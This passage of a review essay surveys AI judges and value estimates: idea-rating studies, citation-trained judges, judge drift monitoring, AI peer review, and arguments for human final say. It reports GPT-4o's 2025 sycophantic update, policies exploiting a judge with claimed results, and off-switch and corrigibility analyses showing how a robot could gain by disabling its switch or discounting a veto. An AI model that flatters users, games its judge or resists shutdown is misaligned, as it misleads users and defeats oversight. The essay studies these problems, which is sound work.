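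Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ideas that experts had already rated. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on how to prompt language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers did not know whether a person or the system had written their idea. They each spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper about the results, which other experts then reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

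All the scores in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores had fallen significantly more and were lower on every measure. With only 43 projects, these final differences could be due to chance, so they do not establish that the human ideas were better.

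The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and some said their rating depended on it. Afterwards, almost all of them considered the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Some AI proposals were too ambitious for a three-month project. Six of them called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones, which made the work less convincing, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

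The effectiveness scores come closest to an outcome check, because reviewers could compare the method's results with those of existing methods. The later excitement scores are still human valuations, but they are better informed because reviewers had seen results they previously had to guess. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an experiment can't make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised familiar methods more easily once they saw them worked out in detail.

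Si and colleagues also tested whether the early scores predicted the later ones within each group. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few projects, these figures can't rule out a moderate relationship. For the AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. Still, the results show no sign that the early ratings predicted well which projects would succeed.

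This matters for any judge that learns from experts' opinions of untested ideas, including the ratings in *TASTE* and in the survey by Bao and colleagues. A judge that reproduced such ratings perfectly would also reproduce the experts' optimism about methods that don't work. Some disagreement with experts could be an improvement, if experiments supported the judge. However, the study is limited to prompting methods and to ideas from a model that is now more than two years old. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better.

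### Learning to predict citations

Experiments are expensive, but millions of published papers already have citation counts. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used these counts to train a model called Scientific Judge. They paired papers from the same field and period, and trained the model to predict from titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The training data contained about 720,000 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

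The accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 pairs of papers it had not trained on. The increase was fairly steady, roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data. By this measure, the model's value estimates moved closer to the research community's valuations during training. This is expected when training rewards this agreement and the papers being judged don't change.

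Tong and colleagues also used the strict rule, so part of the gain may again come from better consistency. Their smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and it could only have started that low because its answers depended on the order of the papers. If the 30-billion-parameter model's answer changed with the order on, for example, 20% of pairs before training and 6% afterwards, its ordinary pairwise agreement would have risen from 79.7% to 85.7%, a gain of 6 points instead of 13.

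Training also raised accuracy on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data, from 71.7% to 83.1%. On the 194 pairs from September to December, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. Those papers appeared after the original model's release, so the model can't have been trained on them before. Accuracy also rose when both papers came from the same academic, so the judge was not just recognising famous names or universities.

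The test pairs were easier than many real choices because one paper had to have at least twice as many citations as the other and, in the main test, at least 32 more. A laboratory choosing between two promising proposals would often face a smaller difference. GPT-5.4 also reached this level without training on citations, scoring 81.6% on the main test.

### What a citation count measures

Citation counts can show whether a prediction of citations was right, but they don't directly measure a paper's value, because researchers cite papers for many reasons. A paper may provide a convenient dataset, belong to a crowded field or contain an error that others want to correct. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. The counts for the 2025 papers in their study date from July 2026, so even the oldest of these papers had only about a year and a half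 to attract citations.

Scientific Judge also became better at predicting which of two papers had received much more attention in the news and on social media, with its accuracy rising from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues regard this as evidence that its judgement generalises. It could equally mean that the judge had learned what makes a paper popular, which only partly overlaps with scientific value.

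Using the AI judge to choose research topics could make citations a worse measure of value. If many laboratories chose topics for their predicted citations, more researchers would write about those topics and cite each other. The predictions would then come true even if the topics were no more valuable than others.

### Writing ideas to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to write ideas that the judge would choose. For each published paper, the model generated eight follow-up ideas, each written as a title and an abstract. A 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This is the step where overoptimisation could occur.

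GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro assessed the results, without human raters, by voting on which of two ideas would receive more citations. They followed the same instructions that the judge had followed during training. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the ideas followed up papers published after the training period.

Much of this gain did not depend on learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues used the judge model before its citation training as the reward model, the resulting policy won 73.0% and 70.5% of the comparisons. Using the trained judge instead raised these win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points. With 200 comparisons in each test, the standard error of either difference is about 4 points, so the citation training probably did help the policy win more of the models' votes.

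It is unknown whether the ideas became better. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that the three models together picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of their benchmark pairs. But that figure comes from papers that people wrote and published, not from ideas optimised to score well with a judge. The voting models may also share the judge's weaknesses, such as a possible bias towards fashionable topics.

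The policy could also learn to exploit the judge by claiming impressive results for experiments that nobody has run. Published abstracts usually report findings, and strong findings attract citations. Scientific Thinker was instructed to write its abstract as if for a typical academic paper, even though an idea has no findings yet. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues avoided this problem by removing results from their descriptions.

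Tong and colleagues did not test for overoptimisation. Such a test would require scientists to rate ideas from several stages of the Thinker's training. Si and colleagues showed that scientists can be too optimistic about untested ideas, so someone would also have to carry out a sample of the ideas. Tong and colleagues name this as future work.

### Whether the question was worth asking

Experiments can show whether a method works, and citation databases can show whether other researchers used a paper, but neither can fully establish whether the question deserved the effort. The tests by Wen and colleagues and by Mule and colleagues compare pairs of methods with the same goal, so the results don't measure whether that goal is worthwhile. Wen and colleagues also excluded papers whose main aim was to rethink or understand a problem, because those papers had no suitable results to predict.

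Ranking ideas by their chance of success could lead to a poor choice even if the forecasts were perfect. Suppose one idea has an 80% chance of slightly improving a benchmark, and another has a 10% chance of solving a problem 20 times as important. If the small improvement is worth 1, the expected values are 0.8 and 2, so the second idea is better, but a judge trained to predict success would rank the first one higher. Experiments can check these probabilities over many such forecasts, but the factor of 20 comes from people's views about what matters.

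Even for the part that experiments can check, a laboratory sees results only for the ideas it tries. It could address this by trying a random sample of the ideas its judge rejects, much as AlphaZero's developers had the program play some apparently lost games to the end. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, each idea would cost about $2,700 in wages, or about $53,000 for 20, before computing and reviews. If a quarter of the rejected ideas worked, there would be only about a 2% chance of finding fewer than two successes among the 20, so even this small sample could expose a serious error.

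Asking people again later is the closest substitute for an outcome that measures a question's worth. Researchers could record how models and experts rank a set of questions today, then have a new panel rank them in five or ten years, when more is known about where each led. This test would still rely on human valuations, and the panel would know more about the questions people had pursued than about those they had dropped.

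## Automated judges and feedback signals in use

People who judge a chatbot can change their minds within days. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. Three days later, the company concluded that the model had become too agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update the next day.

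About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the episode involved far more users and higher stakes than any of the experiments above. But it had no control group, and the account of its causes comes from OpenAI itself.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, explains that several reward signals shape ChatGPT during reinforcement learning, reflecting, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of users and brought in newer data.

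Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' reactions scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the second signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If another change with the same bias takes a further 20% of the weight from the main signal, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Either change alone would have left the frank answer ahead.

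Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

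OpenAI first tried to limit the damage on the night of 27 April by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Restoring the earlier version took about another 24 hours. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when user trials looked good.

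### Quick approval and considered judgement

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, that it focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone who asks about a plan to leave their job might give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up, then rate it differently a month later, after following the advice. The hurried readers in the study by Wen and colleagues also approved of answers they would have rejected with more time, but they were judging matters of fact, whereas a flattering answer can contain no false statements.

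The episode therefore looks like a case where measured approval differed from what users valued on reflection, but OpenAI published no figures for either. It did not report asking the trial users again after a few weeks. It withdrew the update based on early usage, user feedback, internal signals and its published guidelines for the model, which discourage sycophancy. Some users may have preferred the new version even on reflection. There is stronger evidence that the trial results differed from the company's own considered judgement than that they differed from the judgement of most users.

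The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, the company would have to train the same model with and without them and have people compare the results. OpenAI's account does not show whether this was overoptimisation, because the new mixture of rewards may have favoured flattery from the first training step.

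Expert testers were closer to the truth than user trials this time, but that doesn't show they are more reliable in general. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about most new versions, their doubts here were weak evidence of a problem.

A company also chooses what to disclose. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin". In a blog entry also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Both accounts followed a failure that users could see. Failures that nobody outside a company notices may never be disclosed, so published accounts can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

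### When the cases change

Companies also use LLM judges to monitor chatbots after release, and a judge that agreed with people during testing can stop agreeing with them later. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this judge drift. Their judges rated online shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5. Each run contained 500 turns, and after turn 214 the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-rated and low-rated cases.

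In one version, a larger language model rewrote the judge's scoring rubric at six scheduled points, using human ratings of the turns so far. It made no rewrites between turns 163 and 265, so the judge had the same instructions just before and just after the change. Even so, when the judge was a small GPT model, its average error rose from 0.37 points to 0.66 in what the researchers call Low–First streams.

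The published percentages imply that the judge's original instructions would have had an error of more than 0.8 before the change and about 0.6 after it, so the new cases were not simply harder. The rewritten rubric had probably become too closely fitted to the earlier cases. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but not established.

Later rewriting only partly reversed the rise in error, which was still 0.69 after the first scheduled rewriting that followed the change and 0.52 after the last. Other ways of improving the instructions were less sensitive to the change. With an open Gemma model as the judge, one method that selected example ratings for the prompt had an error of 0.56 before the change and 0.53 after it. A version of the rubric method went from 0.34 to 1.04, giving it the lowest error of any method on familiar cases but the highest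 on new ones. Each figure is a median of only three runs.

The researchers also tried rewriting the rubric whenever recent errors became too large, instead of on a schedule. The most responsive setting reduced the GPT judge's error over the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47. However, the judge received an accurate human rating immediately after every turn. A company whose customers occasionally press a thumbs-up button would get much less feedback, and OpenAI found that such feedback can favour the wrong answers.

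### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

When a chatbot's scores from an automated judge fall, the chatbot may have got worse, or the judge's supplier may have replaced the model behind the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart using a fixed set of "anchors", old items that people have already rated. The current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new items. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

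Scores vary from one anchor to the next, so the method needs a rule for deciding when a difference is more than chance. All ratings run from 0 to 1. For each anchor, Li calculates

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and compares it with q, the average of g over all the anchors under the original judge. The test works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and each anchor multiplies the total by

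1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score is known. If the judge hasn't changed, q − g averages zero and the bets make no profit on average. The probability that the total ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. One of the tests used five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, with separate bets for a harsher and a more lenient judge. That makes ten series of bets, so an alarm at 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

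Suppose a new judge scores every anchor 0.2 lower than before. Then g falls by 0.1, and with λ = 1 each anchor multiplies the total by 1.1. The alarm goes off after 49 anchors, or about 245 new items if the judge scores one anchor for every five.

A second monitor tracks the judge's scores for the chatbot's new answers and raises an alarm if they fall. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the second monitor's alarm, the method reports a change in the judge. Otherwise, it reports a change in the chatbot.

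Li tested this with 200 anchors on ratings of chatbot answers and on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. In the hardest test, the judge received stricter instructions, which lowered most of its scores for chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15. The table shows the verdicts on those answers when the anchor alarm could sound as many as 300 items after the other alarm. Each row covers 60 runs.

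| What had changed | Verdict: nothing | Verdict: product | Verdict: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Product | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

Li counts 110 of the last 120 runs as correct. In 53 of those, however, the product had also got worse, and the method attributes such cases to the judge by design. A company that stopped investigating at that point would miss the fault in its product. For summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores further, the method blamed the judge in all 120 runs. (The paper's text gives this as 240, but its table lists 120.)

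The method also detected a real change of model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores. It did so in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and 50 of 60 with summaries, after about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the product, but Li points out that this is partly because the second monitor responds only to falling scores.

The number of anchors matters a great deal. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had been made artificially harsher. Checking more often costs more, but the whole system still cost only about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

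Fixed anchors can't reveal the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues produced. Their judge did not change between turns 163 and 265, so its scores for old anchors would have stayed the same while it misjudged the new cases. Anchors also wouldn't expose a policy that had learned to exploit the judge during training. The policy's scores would rise and the anchor scores would stay the same, so neither would indicate a problem. As with self-rewarding models, finding such errors requires human ratings of current outputs.

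### AI reviewers at scientific conferences

AI conferences have a strong reason to automate some judgements. Submissions to ICML, one of the largest, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Reviewers assess whether research is sound, original and important, so conferences offer a test of AI value estimates under real conditions, but organisers have mostly given AI a narrower task than making these assessments.

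At ICLR 2025, a language model commented on the human reviews instead of judging the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews. If a selected review contained vague criticism, an apparent misunderstanding or an unprofessional remark, the reviewer privately received optional suggestions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The rate is still 22.4% if it includes, as unrevised, the selected reviews that received no suggestions, mostly because they needed none, so the suggestions clearly led to more revisions.

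Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure applies only to reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The suggestions made reviews clearer but did not noticeably change which papers were accepted. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

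The organisers of AAAI-26 had an AI system review all 22,977 papers, which took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Every AI review was labelled as such and appeared beside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI told reviewers that only people would decide which papers went on to the second phase.

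In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and gave too much weight to minor issues. The most common complaint in their written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

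A separate test by Biswas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had a language model plant 783 flaws in copies of published papers. The reviewing system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. It was thus better at finding flaws in correctness, which someone can check, than in significance, which depends on what researchers value.

The survey has several weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors gave about 65% of the ratings of human reviews, while members of the main reviewing committee gave about 65% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare different groups of people. OpenAI also donated the computing credits. Because every paper received an AI review, there was no control group to show whether the AI reviews affected decisions. Only 13.8% of the reviewers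 and committee members who answered said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Some reviewers have AI write their reviews, including the scores. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used labels from a text detector that classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews, they tested how well the average scores of each kind predicted acceptance. The human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, and the AI-generated scores did so about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This does not show that the human scores were closer to the papers' true quality, because the people who made the decisions had seen the scores and may have trusted the human reviews more.

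Baumann and colleagues also had AI systems review 60 of the papers. The AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores, but at 0.49 with each other. Disagreement among the human reviewers would explain part of the difference. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another conference, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. Still, the AI reviewers seem to have had preferences in common that the human reviewers did not share. They also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for a GPT model and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

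The researchers next gave a language model each paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised the AI scores by 0.45 on average without adding any new scientific results. This rewriting resembles a single step of optimisation against a judge, and any author could do it within the rules. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly higher score, so human reviewers would have to compare the two versions to show how much of the increase was a mistake.

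*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a controlled trial of AI use by reviewers. At ICML 2026, some papers and reviewers were randomly assigned to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper's quality or identify its strengths and weaknesses. Acceptance rates were almost the same (27.0% and 26.5%), as were average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer, and the conference's area chairs rated them slightly higher.

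Both policies reserved judgement for people, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if AI supplied the judgements. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the organisers had detected only 506 reviewers under the ban using LLMs, in 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews at the conference), and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. Those reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, so even in a randomised trial, researchers can no longer assume that the control group's judgements are entirely human.

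## Whether human judgement should have the last word

Human judgement has the last word if it prevails whenever it conflicts with a system's value estimate. AAAI-26 and ICML 2026 both left the decision on each paper to people, at least officially. Some arguments for giving people the last word depend on their being more accurate than the system, while others would hold even if they were not.

### People as the standard

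When human valuation is itself the standard, as with the two goldfish poems, an AI system's value estimate seems to have no authority to overrule it. An election result likewise stands even if an opinion poll predicted a different winner.

But people can be wrong about what they value. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people sometimes choose things that harm them because they lack information, suffer from addiction or give too little weight to the future. Others have grown used to hardship and ask for less than they would otherwise want. A system that treated every choice as final would reproduce these mistakes.

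Gabriel considers aligning AI instead with the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Someone would then have to decide how to correct the choices people actually make. Even well-informed people may also want to harm themselves or others.

This objection gives more reason to doubt people's first reactions than to deny people the last word. A prediction that someone would change their mind after learning more is itself a value estimate, and that person can confirm or reject it when asked again. Similarly, if many voters misread a ballot, the remedy is to hold a second vote rather than let pollsters choose the government.

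It isn't always possible to ask people again. Gabriel notes that powerful AI systems may act too fast for people to direct them continuously, so the systems would need to make sound decisions by default. People could set the defaults in advance and review the results, but not approve each decision.

A moral realist, who believes that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, could add that even considered human views may be mistaken. Gabriel answers that in practice developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. A system that overruled everyone for the sake of true values would rely on its own estimate of them, and checking outcomes could not show that the estimate was right.

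### Legitimacy

Even if a system could predict everyone's considered valuations perfectly, people might want to make the decisions themselves. Gabriel uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. He tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, partly for safety and partly because they value their autonomy.

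Disagreement about values is another reason to give people control. Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Building the theory into powerful AI would then impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles, such as finding common ground in human rights or holding votes and public discussions.

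Human control does not make a decision legitimate if the people in control have no right to decide for everyone else. The 80 or so contractors who judged summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI would be a poor authority on how a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should discuss abortion. The company would still be imposing their verdict on users, even though humans had reached it.

A related argument is about accountability. A named official can explain a decision, face an appeal and lose their job over it, and a model can't. But holding the official responsible is fair only if they had the time and power to decide differently.

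### Preferences that people construct

Developers who fit a reward model assume that people already have preferences and reveal them, with some noise, when they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health. The paper models a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then chooses.

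People sometimes can't weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding $100 to one would settle the choice, but someone who can't weigh security against freedom would probably remain undecided. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this kind of indecision, because it gives every pair of options either a difference in score or a tie.

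A model trained on people's past choices may predict those choices well but have nothing to predict on a new question, because people have not yet thought it through and formed a preference. A system that acted on its estimate before they did so would be deciding the question for them.

This account is also a reason to distrust quick human verdicts. If people construct preferences as they answer, the wording of the question can affect their answers, and so can a chatbot that has just flattered them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation. They also conclude that an AI assistant should follow standards suited to its role and agreed by everyone with a stake in them, not simply its user's preferences. Their argument supports human authority over those standards more clearly than it supports a user's veto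 over each answer.

### When it pays to defer

Another argument for human control is that people can catch errors that a system can't detect. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the act or switches the robot off, which has a value of zero.

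Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person decides wrongly with probability e. The average value of acting at once is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the robot defers, the result is +10 when the act is good and the person allows it, and −10 when the act is bad and the person allows it by mistake. The average is

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Deferring is better than acting when the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the error rate of a robot that always acts.

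| Probability that the act is good (p) | Person's error rate (e) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 9 | 8.5 |

A person who errs 10% of the time raises the average result from 2 to 5 when p is 0.6, but lowers it from 9 to 8.5 when p is 0.95.

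The limit on e also depends on how much harm a bad act does. If it does 100 units of harm instead of 10, deferring at p = 0.95 is worthwhile as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time, so even a mediocre judge is worth consulting when the system is nearly certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible, because the person's decision then provides useful information. They also derive a formula for the advantage of deferring when the robot's belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

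advantage = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the act as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person never errs and the mean of the robot's estimate is 1, deferring gains 0.08 on average when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 when it is 2, so deferring is more valuable when the robot is more uncertain. If the person flips a coin, S is zero and deferring loses 0.5 on average.

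The researchers give the example of a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car, who is a poor judge and should not have an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, since it would then achieve little, especially if it had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

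### When the system's confidence is wrong

The rule for deferring depends on p, the system's learned estimate of the probability that an act is good, and this estimate may have drifted. Suppose a good act gains 10, a bad act loses 10, and a blocked act gains nothing. If the system gives a probability of 0.95 to a group of acts of which only 60% are good, the rule would have it act without asking, for an estimated average gain of 9. The actual average gain would be 2, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time would gain 5. Optimising against the estimate makes such overconfidence more likely, and the rule would then remove human review from the cases that most need it.

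A veto may not help if the system treats it only as evidence. With p at 0.95 and e at 0.1, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the act is good after a veto as

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

By the system's own estimate, the person has probably made a mistake, and acting still has a positive expected value.

This is closely related to the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, describes it as an objection from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The off-switch game is an example of that approach. The robot in the game defers because the person knows something about the robot's goal that the robot doesn't, and this reason disappears as the robot learns more about people. If p starts at 0.6, one favourable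 piece of evidence that is right 90% of the time raises it to 0.93. The robot then no longer gains by deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time.

The prospect of learning can also give a robot a reason to disable its off switch now. Suppose the robot could study records of people's behaviour and then decide with an error rate of 2%. With p at 0.6, disabling the switch, studying the records and then deciding would be worth 5.8, compared with 5 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

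A robot that had learned what people value might do little harm by acting alone. The danger is that the true goal may not be among those it considers possible. In the 2022 account's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. It could learn the colour from people, but nothing they said about colours would stop it from making paperclips.

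A system can't always become certain of a person's goal by watching them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, an observer who sees that action can't be certain which goal is the true one. For example, someone filling a kettle may want tea or coffee. The remaining uncertainty is a reason to ask them, but only while the system expects a useful answer. If it expects to learn nothing more, its best policy by its own estimates is to choose the action with the highest average value across the possible goals.

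*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can also remove a system's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. In 10% of systems, the reward function has a sign error, so the risky option appears to be worth 2 or 54. The system can learn from the person's instructions which case applies, but both of these values are greater than 1, so a faulty system chooses the risky option regardless. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time, and the average result is about −1 even with the best instructions.

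Adding a shutdown command makes no difference if the faulty system decides for itself whether to obey. If programmers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, a cautious person can get 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the system can take a route where the command is unavailable. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, the system shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward equals what the system would otherwise expect to receive, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but not when avoiding it would leave it slightly better off.

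Carey therefore argues for shutdown commands that depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the system having learned the right values. A laboratory could similarly let people reject an idea or stop a training run regardless of the system's score. In the example above, deferring to people when the system reports 95% loses 0.5 per decision if the estimate is right and gains 3 if the true figure is 60%. Deferring is better on average if the chance of such an error is greater than one in seven.

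### What happens when people decide last

The case for a human check assumes that people make few enough mistakes, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy many of the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the algorithm recommends. None of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely.

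Green concludes from earlier research that people are generally poor at judging when to override an algorithm. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, one study found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

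It can be hard to tell a mistake from a difference in values. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may have overestimated the risk, or may give public safety more weight relative to a defendant's liberty. Data on later crimes could reveal an overestimate, but could not settle how much weight public safety should have. Unequal treatment of defendants with the same score is harder to defend on either ground.

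Green also worries that human oversight creates a false sense of security and shifts the blame for a bad algorithm onto front-line staff. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies explain in writing why it is appropriate, give evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. The public would then have the last word on whether to use the system.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. The table compares the average performance of people working with AI with that of people alone, and with that of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The differences are in standard deviations.

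| Tasks | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| People did better than AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| AI did better than people | AI alone | −0.54 |
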